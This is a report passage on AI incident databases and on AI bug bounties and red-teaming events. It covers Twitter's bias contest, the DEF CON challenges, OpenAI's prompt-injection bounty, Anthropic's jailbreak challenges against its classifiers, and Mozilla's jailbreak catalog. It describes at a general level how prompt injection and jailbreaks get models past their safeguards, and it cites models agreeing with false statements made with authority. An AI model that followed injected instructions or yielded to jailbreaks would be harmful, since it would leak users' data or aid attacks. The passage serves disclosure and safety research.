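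In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands published guidance on setting up vulnerability disclosure programs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). Organizations will adopt the guidance at different times, so researchers will be able to compare early adopters with late ones, although the organizations most willing to act on reports will probably adopt it first.

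## What the records of AI incident databases show

CVE's founders had to recruit the companies whose products would carry its numbers. The AI Incident Database (AIID), modeled partly on CVE, avoided this by collecting news stories about AI going wrong, which requires no company's consent. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began with a spreadsheet in late 2018 and had early help from the nonprofit Partnership on AI. When the site opened to the public in November 2020, visitors could search thousands of pages of text, according to the AIID blog.

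Press coverage supplied the database's first entries. It also made reporting easier and safer, because forwarding a published article takes little time and carries almost no legal risk. But it limited the database mostly to what journalists could find out.

### From news story to numbered incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a public web form. Most submissions are news articles, and the rest include academic papers, court filings and social media posts. An editor decides whether the event fits the AIID's definition of an incident, "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. If it does, the editor adds the report to an existing incident or opens a new one with its own number. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that each incident had between 1 and 58 reports.

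Deciding what counts as one incident is hard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch families whom officials wrongly accused of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. All of those families share one entry, while crashes involving the same model of car often have separate entries. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of the number of people harmed.

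The table combines totals from the AIID's staff and from researchers who used its data. The last column shows the average monthly increase since the previous row.

| Date | Incidents | Reports | Incidents added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 500 | 2,500 | – |
| August 2024 | 750 | 3,300 | about 17 |
| March 2025 | 962 | 4,743 | about 30 |
| October 2025 | 1,200 | 5,300 | about 34 |
| May 2026 | 1,460 | 6,173 | about 37 |

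Counts by the year incidents happened have risen faster. Surfshark (2023) reports fewer than ten a year from 2010 to 2014 and 91 in 2022, and TechRound (2026) reports 346 in 2025. The 2025 total is almost four times the 2022 figure, but the 2022 figure dates from May 2023 and has probably grown since, because editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

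### One main contributor and 400,000 readers

The AI Incident Database publishes a leaderboard of the people who submit reports. As of July 2026, its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 3,336 reports. Anonymous contributors had submitted 934 in total, and Khoa Lam, a former editor, was next with 417.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Atherton alone therefore supplied about 57 percent of all submissions and roughly 60 percent of the incidents. The 121 named contributors other than Atherton and Lam averaged about ten reports each, but Richards and colleagues found that most people submit only one.

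In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 96 named submitters to the AIID. The database gained only about 27 more while nearly doubling in size. It grows mainly through its own editor's work, so it has not reached critical mass. It resembles OSVDB in its later years, when paid staff entered the vulnerabilities.

The database could lose much of its intake if Atherton left. The work already seems to be stretching its staff. Only Atherton and McGregor are now listed as incident editors. The summaries of new incidents on the AIID's blog came out monthly for much of 2022 to 2024, but now cover three months at a time. The latest, from August 2026, covers May to July.

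Readers have been much easier to attract. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that the site had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. That November, it transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor wonders whether some of those users were AI agents. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free, and hosting costs spiked.

McGregor doubts that philanthropic grants suit long-term maintenance and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell AI governance and compliance services. Sponsors get early access to data and a say in the database's development. Some companies in the field already benefit without paying the AIID. McGregor writes that a Google search for the site's address returned a first page full of advertisements from companies that had bought the search term. OSVDB's maintainers complained about the same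 kind of free riding, but the AIID has so far responded by asking those companies for money.

### Four other collections

Other organizations have tried different ways of collecting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

| Collection | Opened | How material arrives | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 2020 | Public submissions, human editors | Growing |
| AIAAIC | 2019 | Public submissions, human editors | In use, growth uncertain |
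| OECD monitor | 2023 | Software selects news stories | Growing |
| AI Vulnerability Database | By 2024 | Reports of weaknesses in AI systems | Uncertain |
| MITRE ATLAS incident sharing | 2024 | Organizations submit incidents | Uncertain |

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is the closest to the AIID in method. Richards and colleagues described it as actively maintained in 2025, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew on it to study 1,331 incidents involving children. Its coverage leans heavily toward the United States, which accounted for 424 incidents, or 46.9 percent, in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), so the collection then had about 900.

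The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that needs no contributors. A commercial news service supplies groups of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. By May 2026 the monitor had 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many incidents as the AIID.

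Many of those are duplicates, however. The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AIID, a much smaller database, had 12 matching entries, six of which were individual cases. The two searches used different filters, so the comparison is rough.

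The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and MITRE ATLAS are closer to the security registries in the previous section. AVID, like the AIID, took inspiration from CVE, but it records weaknesses in AI systems even if they haven't harmed anyone. ATLAS is MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems. In October 2024, MITRE added a program that lets organizations submit incidents and receive anonymized data about others. There is too little public evidence to say whether AVID or ATLAS is growing, static or dormant. Outsiders can't easily check MITRE's program because it shares its data with members.

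### How much the entries explain

Engineers who want to avoid repeating a failure need to know its cause. In 2024, only 188 of the AIID's roughly 750 incidents, about a quarter, had labels for technical causes. Some of those labels were guesses, which the annotators marked as "potential". *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) called this kind of labeling time-consuming and speculative.

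Companies hold most of the missing facts. The AIID tried to get them by inviting developers and the organizations using their systems to respond publicly to incidents, and its editors began tagging the responses in 2023. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that 97 percent of these reports did not meet the AIID's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or a quote a journalist had obtained from a spokesperson. Only five were official statements a company had volunteered, and none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

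In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor attributes this silence to fear of liability. He concedes that after eight years, the network of shared databases he wanted companies and governments to contribute to "has not materialized in the way we hoped." Starting without companies' consent solved the database's cold-start problem, but it didn't change the incentives that keep companies from adding what they know.

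Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Macrae examined a crash where a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organization's culture. Regulators had investigated that crash and published their findings, which rarely happens with the other incidents in the AIID. Fuller records might make similar analysis possible for more of them.

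Near misses are also scarce, as one would expect when journalists choose the stories. The AIID accepts them, and one early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. It also has a separate category for "issues," which are possible harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. In June 2026 these made up 403 of 6,330 reports, or 6 percent, according to eDiscovery Today (2026). Hazards make up 37 percent of the OECD monitor's entries, but they can include articles about dangers that nobody has yet encountered.

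Almost everything in the AI Incident Database (AIID) was already public when it was added. Some of it may still count as safety-relevant information, because a hospital manager buying diagnostic software is unlikely to have read about a failure at another hospital years earlier. The database makes such reports easier to find, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants to know why a competitor's model failed.

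### What MIT's classifications can support

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the AIID's entries by type of risk, apparent cause and severity of harm, among other things. It labels about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2 percent as happening before the system was deployed. In its data, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to AI systems that were incapable or unreliable fell.

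The second trend does not show that AI became more reliable. If the press reports 50 incidents caused by unreliable systems every year, while reports of deepfake scams rise from 10 to 150, the share of incidents caused by unreliable systems falls from 83 to 25 percent.

The tracker lists at most three incidents a year involving socioeconomic or environmental harm. Such harms tend to build up slowly and rarely produce a single event that a newspaper would report, so we can't tell from the low count whether they are rare.

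The model's labels seem to be about as reliable as a person's. The MIT researchers say that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, though Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, noted that nobody had fully validated the model. Mengesha and colleagues ran a small test of another language-model classifier. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on whether an AIID entry described an injury involving a self-driving vehicle averaged 0.69 between the model and human raters, and 0.56 among the humans. The low agreement among humans suggests that many entries are ambiguous, which a better model would not fix.

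The classifications are therefore useful for finding similar cases and describing what the press covers, but they can't show how common any type of harm is.

### Why the count can rise when harm does not

Three things determine how many incidents a press-based database records:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in a year, and one use in 10,000 causes harm. If 2 percent of the 1,000 harms reach the database, it records 20 incidents. The next year, use doubles and the rate of harm halves, so there are again 1,000 harms. But journalists have become more interested, and 6 percent of the harms reach the database. It records 60 incidents, three times as many, although the number of harms is unchanged and each use is safer.

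Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm suggests that incident reports can rise much faster than harm. Between 2024 and 2025, AIID entries on this subject rose from 2 to 12. Over the same period, the researchers estimated, US conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of conversations with bad responses therefore grew by about two thirds, but their share of the total fell by almost half. Anyone who looked only at the sixfold rise in entries would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The estimates could be far off, however, because they assume that figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT apply to other companies' chatbots.

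Self-driving cars allow a more direct test, because companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compared those reports with the AIID's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most four incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Allowing for a delay of up to six months in press coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

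The researchers also used each series to classify every month into a phase, such as rapid expansion or a stable level of risk. The two classifications agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. (The paper gives the number of months as 85, but the stated period contains 74, so the exact figures need checking.)

This test is somewhat harsh on the AIID because some of the mismatch comes from comparing different sets of cars. The AIID's entries include crashes of Teslas under a driver's supervision and a few incidents outside California, while the state's reports cover only companies with permits to test there. The entries also contained useful information that the monthly totals did not. Abraham and colleagues found that a person who read the entries closely could identify two of the most important changes in California, the arrival of Cruise's robotaxis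 in 2022 and their withdrawal in 2023.

Press coverage can also understate the growth in incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, and suggests that this growing underreporting probably outweighs the effect of extra publicity. Atherton told Booth that the recent rise partly reflects media scrutiny, but also that published reports capture only a fraction of the harm people experience. The growth in deepfake incidents is probably real. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the deepfake entries for public interest, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of deepfake software, measured by its popularity on GitHub. The adjusted level still rose in 2022 and stayed high through September 2025, although popularity on GitHub is a crude measure of how much people use a tool.

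The habits of the people submitting reports also affect the figures. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stop looking for more articles about an incident when new articles add nothing or when they run out of time. The AIID has seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this number may reflect the interests of a few editors. One person supplies more than half of the reports, so readers could mistake a change in that person's reading or working hours for a change in how often incidents happen.

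### Documented uses and the question of prevention

The AIID's clearest influence has been on standards. McGregor says that its staff helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, which then prompted work at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. The OECD's *safety and security are not the same* says only that the two bodies are considering whether to build on the framework. It also warns that the framework lacks information that security teams need, such as how an attacker could exploit a weakness.

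The database has also influenced news coverage. In early 2026, Atherton wrote on the database's blog that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model." Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The database relies largely on news stories, so a reader who treated the blog post and the article as independent confirmation would have counted some of the same evidence twice. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, cite the episode as a reason to be more careful about such statements.

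Researchers have used the entries to check what companies tell investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that listed companies disclosed in their filings. The comparison leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

There is less evidence of use by people who build or deploy AI. McGregor writes that central banks, corporations and consultants rely on the database, but names no decision that any of them changed. The best-documented case is Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors the AIID. Its software uses a language model to summarize the purpose of the AI system in each past incident, then compares these summaries with a client's planned uses of AI. A company planning to offer programmers automatic code suggestions, for example, might see an incident in which another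 product suggested unlicensed code. Kornilova and colleagues explain how the matching works but don't say whether any client canceled or changed a project because of it.

Critics have argued since at least 2022 that press reports contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake. Richards and colleagues agree and conclude that the AIID has fallen short of its original mission. They think its value is in showing how companies, victims and lawmakers react after something goes wrong. For instance, they found that incidents involving a well-known technology company often drew no official response, while anonymous deepfakes led to some of the strongest demands for new laws.

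The editors reply that an incomplete record is better than none. "Without tracking failures, we can't fix them," Atherton told Booth. McGregor argues that without a shared record, every product team starts from zero. Paeth and colleagues add that even mandatory reports would have gaps, because companies may not have kept the relevant logs. They say similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

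The comparison with aviation supports critics of the AI Incident Database more than its editors, because aviation investigators can examine the wreckage and publish what they find, while the database's editors usually have only news articles. But neither side has much evidence about whether such databases prevent failures. The claim that they prevent nothing is hard to prove, because a company that reads about a failure may drop a similar project without telling anyone.

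Better information from the people who witness failures would help, and FLARE-AI plans to route their reports to databases, as a later section explains. McGregor more modestly recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make individual products safer, but competitors and the public would learn nothing from it.

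## Results of AI bug bounties and public red-teaming events

AI developers can find some failures before journalists do by inviting outsiders to look for them. In red teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can learn its weaknesses. AI bug bounties pay people to do this. Participants test the system themselves, so their reports can include technical detail that news articles rarely have.

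### Twitter's bias contest

In September 2020, users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping software tended to pick white faces over Black ones. Twitter's researchers confirmed the bias and found that the software also favored women over men. The company cut back its use of the software in May 2021, then offered prizes to outsiders who could find harms its researchers had missed. Twitter (2021) called the contest the industry's first "algorithmic bias bounty competition."

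The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter, and Twitter supplied the model and the code. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* reports that the team had eight entries a few hours before the deadline and four times as many the next morning. Staff then had less than 48 hours to grade them.

Twitter's contest offered five prizes totaling $7,000, including $3,500 for first place, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that Twitter's model preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely picked out people in wheelchairs, preferred emojis with lighter skin and favored English text over Arabic in memes. Twitter's own study had treated race as only Black or white, so the company learned a lot for the prize money. But it was already phasing out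 the software, so its users could gain less from the findings.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team, said the hardest task was writing a scoring system for harms. Entries earned more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged work on harms to small groups, such as trans people. Staff disagreed with some of the judges' choices and added honorable mentions at the last minute.

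Twitter had announced the contest as a one-off. Chowdhury hoped to make it permanent but acknowledged that this would take a lot of investment. The contest had needed approval from top executives, and it led to an NBC News headline calling Twitter's algorithm racist, "ageist, ableist and Islamophobic." By early 2023, Chowdhury had left. Any of these factors could explain why Twitter never repeated the contest, and the bad publicity may also have discouraged other companies from trying one.

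Chowdhury continued the idea outside Twitter by founding a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, which planned ten bias bounties and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first. Humane Intelligence says it closed its last self-hosted bounty in November 2025 and has been working to move the program to Zindi, a platform for data science contests. There it could draw on people who already enter such contests, much as the Pentagon drew on HackerOne's researchers.

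### Two events at DEF CON

The next large experiments took place at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists that runs events there, wanted the public to test several companies' language models at once. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes how the plan nearly failed. A few companies were interested until ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and people began posting its embarrassing answers online. Company lawyers and publicists then saw the hackers as another source of embarrassment, and by the end of January 2023 the organizers had decided to cancel.

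White House support and a March trial with 30 community college students helped revive the plan. Six AI companies had signed up by the announcement on 4 May, and Cohere and Meta joined later. The companies required that nobody be able to tell which model was whose and that the findings stay private for six months. White House backing probably got the companies to stop waiting for one another, though the successful trial may have helped too.

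The 2024 event was quite different. It concerned a single model, OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, helped judge the reports.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8, anonymous | 1, named |
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Submissions | 6,384 | 200 |
| Submissions per participant | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Rewards | Three graphics cards worth $4,500 each | $7,400 in cash |
| Documented changes | None in the organizers' recap | Model documentation |

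In 2023, graders accepted 2,702 submissions, or 42 percent, although the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give 45.39 percent. Each accepted submission completed one of 21 set tasks, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake. One task asked people to repeat a known attack, so many of the successes can't have been new to the companies. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* gives success rates of 76 percent for faulty math, 61 percent for false geography and 45 percent for false statements about the law.

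Participants also chose their own tasks. They tried to extract a hidden credit card number in 2,350 conversations, but only 275 conversations were about false information on citizens' rights, which could affect how someone votes or defends themselves in court. Having many participants therefore doesn't guarantee much testing of the most important harms.

The organizers learned that many successful attempts looked like ordinary requests, and that a user who spoke with authority could get a model to agree with a false statement, according to the report summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). People might therefore mislead a model by accident. But a buyer could not have used the results to choose between the companies, because the published conversations did not identify them, and because some had supplied research models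 with little safety training while others supplied complete products with extra filters.

The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) presents a public red-teaming event as proof that external red teaming could work for AI at scale. About 2,500 people lined up before the doors opened, which showed that the event could attract participants. The companies may have used the data to fix their models, but the organizers' recap doesn't identify any specific fixes.

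The 2024 organizers asked for much stronger evidence. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the event as "less flashy and more procedural." OLMo had a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Participants had to show that the model systematically failed to meet the claims on its card. The organizers had deliberately included claims that no model could meet.

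*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that judging each report was like a small peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because a report contained one example of a known problem instead of evidence of a pattern. After half a day, the judges raised the main reward tenfold to $500 and added a $50 reward for a single good example, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. So many participants then sent in jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

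One security engineer earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. This included two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus, and the remaining $350 would be seven $50 rewards. McGregor and colleagues believe that this person, a newcomer, would have given up without the early $50 payments. Those payments kept the engineer going long enough to learn what a good report looked like, but the small rewards also attracted mass-produced reports that the judges had to exclude.

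Another participant got OLMo to give legal advice, a use the model card seemed to allow, and some of the advice was false. The developers changed the card to rule out this use. McGregor and colleagues think this makes harm much less likely among responsible users, who would have to read the card first. That seems optimistic, because lawyers who have filed court papers with invented cases probably never read a model card. Still, the 2024 event led to a specific public change with fewer than a quarter as many participants as the 2023 event.

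### The developers' own bounties

OpenAI's security bounty, which opened in April 2023, had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is about 12 a month, three times the monthly number of valid reports at the median HackerOne program that Sridhar and Ng studied. But these were security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products, so the total is little evidence of how well bounties uncover bad behavior by the models.

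On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm but are not conventional security vulnerabilities. The main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. A report qualifies if the attack makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak private data, and works at least half the time. The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways to evade account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for some of them, such as those that produce dangerous biological information. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no reward amounts and did not commit to publishing results.

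In 2024 Anthropic offered bounties for jailbreaking a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, an average of about 16 hours each, and that none succeeded.

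Anthropic then invited the public to try to jailbreak a protected model. From 3 to 10 February 2025, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used something close to one, and the other two used different methods for different levels.

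The invited group had faced a prototype and ten questions instead of eight, so the system may have been easier to beat in February. Opening the bounty to everyone may therefore not be why attacks succeeded then. The results do show that two months without a successful attack was weak evidence that none existed.

Willison (2025), a software developer, criticized the decision to reward only universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a gap. Anthropic kept that rule for its next bounty, in May 2025, which paid up to $25,000. Only invited researchers could take part, so that staff could respond quickly. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) records that the bounty ended within days of its planned end date and that participants moved to a new bounty for the next model. The closing notice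 didn't give the number of participants, findings or payments.

People without an invitation had fewer options. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced its unpaid disclosure program for ordinary security problems with a public bounty, according to HackerOne's archive of program rules. The bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and give an email address for reporting them. Later in 2026, after a dispute over its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity abilities.

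The best comparison of Google and Microsoft is of their disclosure rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. In 2023, Google and Microsoft were the first of these vendors to state that they accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it many times. Google has a separate program for abuse of its products. Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws and changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor. The study did not cover how many AI reports either company received or how much it paid for them.

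Mozilla's 0DIN collects flaws in AI models made by other companies and tests new models against its catalog of known jailbreaks. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) reports that 130 of these worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last drop may be partly because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it. The counts also don't measure resistance to methods that nobody has reported yet. Even so, a jailbreak report can stay useful long after the original model is gone, so the catalog becomes more valuable as it grows.

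### Why model flaws are hard to judge

A conventional software bug usually appears every time someone follows the same steps, but a language model may respond differently to the same prompt. If a jailbreak works 20 percent of the time, someone who tries it ten times has an 89 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and can submit that success without reporting the failed attempts. The organizers of the 2024 DEF CON event guarded against such selective reporting by logging every prompt and answer.

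OpenAI's 50 percent rule deals with the same problem, but the success rate takes work to measure. If an attack's true success rate is 50 percent and a reviewer tries it ten times, the reviewer has a 38 percent chance of seeing fewer than five successes and wrongly rejecting it. More attempts reduce the error but add to the hours per report. The threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and an attacker can often try again.

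The reviewer then has to decide how much the answer matters. McGregor and colleagues found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it or on the laws and customs of the user's country. At a Howard University rehearsal for the 2023 event, the organizers needed about one grader for every five participants, and AI Village's founder lacked the cultural background to grade some submissions. Singapore's government did more to address this problem in its challenge on cultural stereotypes. It worked with nine partner institutes and recruited participants from across Asia-Pacific to test four models in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*.

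Experts can disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic cut off public access. Two weeks later, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the severity was still in dispute. The government said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner." Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. 0DIN attributed the ban to a different jailbreak that a well-known researcher had posted online.

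After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, noting that no agreed scale existed. It runs from 0 to 4 and has four components: how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other ratings.

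Under this scale, a jailbreak's severity changes as other tools improve, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find Log4Shell, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. A bounty that used the scale would therefore have to judge each report against the tools available on the day it arrived. The scale might make disagreements clearer, but it would not have settled the June dispute, in which the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak could do.

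Fixing a confirmed flaw is harder too. A programmer can often repair a software bug by changing a few lines, but a developer who retrains a model or adds a filter usually makes the bad behavior rarer without eliminating it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Filters can also block harmless requests, as those on Fable 5 do because Anthropic set them to block more borderline requests than on earlier models. A bounty's operator would therefore do better to report how often an attack worked before and after the change, and how many harmless requests the new filter blocks, than to simply count repairs.

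### What AI vendors accept

Most AI vendors have not said what they would do with a report of a model flaw. Piao and colleagues found that 36 percent of the 264 AI vendors they studied had no public reporting channel, and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI issues. Among developers of AI models, 8 percent lacked a channel and 48 percent mentioned AI issues. The sample came from lists by the research firm Gartner, so it leans toward established products, and small companies probably do worse on both measures.

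The 48 vendors that mentioned AI were much more willing to accept some types of flaw than others. This table shows how often their policies included or excluded each type.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

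Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that violate a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another, or that threaten their own intellectual property. They tend to exclude flaws in what the model says. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said it excluded them because model safety problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

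Those are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty, but they leave a large gap in reporting. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved these vendors, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about such content. The incident figure reflects press coverage, but it suggests that people have no obvious place to report many of the problems they notice.

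A policy that doesn't mention AI is harder to interpret. The largest group in the study, 115 vendors, had a reporting channel but had not updated its rules for AI. Some of them would accept an AI report anyway. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no AI rules but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. Policies also change quickly. When Piao and colleagues finished collecting them in August 2025, OpenAI handled AI safety issues only through an unpaid channel. Seven months later, it opened a bounty for some of these issues.

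Vendors that paid for AI flaws rarely paid less for them than for other vulnerabilities. Of 33 bounties with public reward information, 20 used the same prices as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. For most flaws that bounties exclude, it is therefore uncertain whether a vendor will look at the report at all.

### Adapting security disclosure

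Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper with data up to June 2025, that any attempt to apply existing security reporting to AI is "doomed to fail," partly because model flaws are hard to fix and reproduce. They add that the same weakness often affects nearly every model, so developers learn little from a list of weaknesses. Outsiders often can't verify a report because the model and its training data are secret, and a flaw may be impossible to trace to its source when one company has built on another's model.

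Much of the old system already works for some AI flaws, so the prediction is too strong as a general statement. huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, had more than 1,500 entries by June 2025, according to a database comparison by Bieringer and colleagues. These were conventional security flaws that reviewers can reproduce, and many have CVE numbers. The AI Vulnerability Database, which has a broader scope, had 53 entries. huntr's rewards may explain part of the difference. When someone can steal data through an AI product, its owner can also treat this as a security vulnerability, whether the cause is a mistake in the code or an instruction hidden in a document.

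The argument is much stronger for jailbreaks and false or harmful answers. In ordinary security disclosure, a researcher keeps a vulnerability secret for a set time so the vendor can fix it. If the vendor can't fix it, the deadline has little purpose, and publication may mainly help attackers. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies release harmful prompts in batches, which would give every developer material for its next round of training. They also suggest reproducing a flaw on a public model when the original model is secret. 0DIN's catalog shows that old attacks can be useful for testing, although 0DIN is not sharing attacks on its own models.

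The 2024 DEF CON event tested, on a small scale, whether a bug bounty could be adapted to AI. It used Bugcrowd's existing software and reward system but required evidence of a pattern instead of the usual single working example. This worked, but staff had to coach participants in person, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without them. A company that receives reports online from strangers would find it hard to provide similar coaching.

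### Narrow scope and broad intake

A narrow scope limits the time staff spend on triage and makes it easier to tell whether a bounty has succeeded. Anthropic asked for one kind of jailbreak involving one kind of danger, and got a clear answer within a week in February 2025. With a broader scope, reviewers spend time on rude answers and known weaknesses, as the judges at DEF CON did. After curl's experience with AI-written reports, a company would understandably be reluctant to pay for every bad answer a chatbot can give.

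But developers can only write narrow rules for dangers they already have in mind. OLMo's false legal advice involved no attack, and the rules of most vendors that mention hallucinations would have excluded it. Twitter's own researchers had likewise not looked for the biases that won prizes in its contest.

Companies can combine a narrow bounty with a broader unpaid channel, such as Anthropic's email address. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors with this kind of arrangement. An unpaid channel is easy to set up, but someone still has to read the messages. Since the company offers no reward and may not act, only people who care a lot about the problem are likely to write.

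OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is slightly more open. It may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. The second condition excludes many of the hardest problems, and a flaw with no known fix may be more dangerous than one an engineer can repair quickly. It might work better to pay a small amount for any well-documented pattern of harm, whether or not the company can fix it, and keep the large rewards for the dangers the company most wants to test. The DEF CON judges' experience suggests that such a program would also need to limit repeated examples of the same weakness from the start.

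## Usage data and audits of shared AI leaderboards

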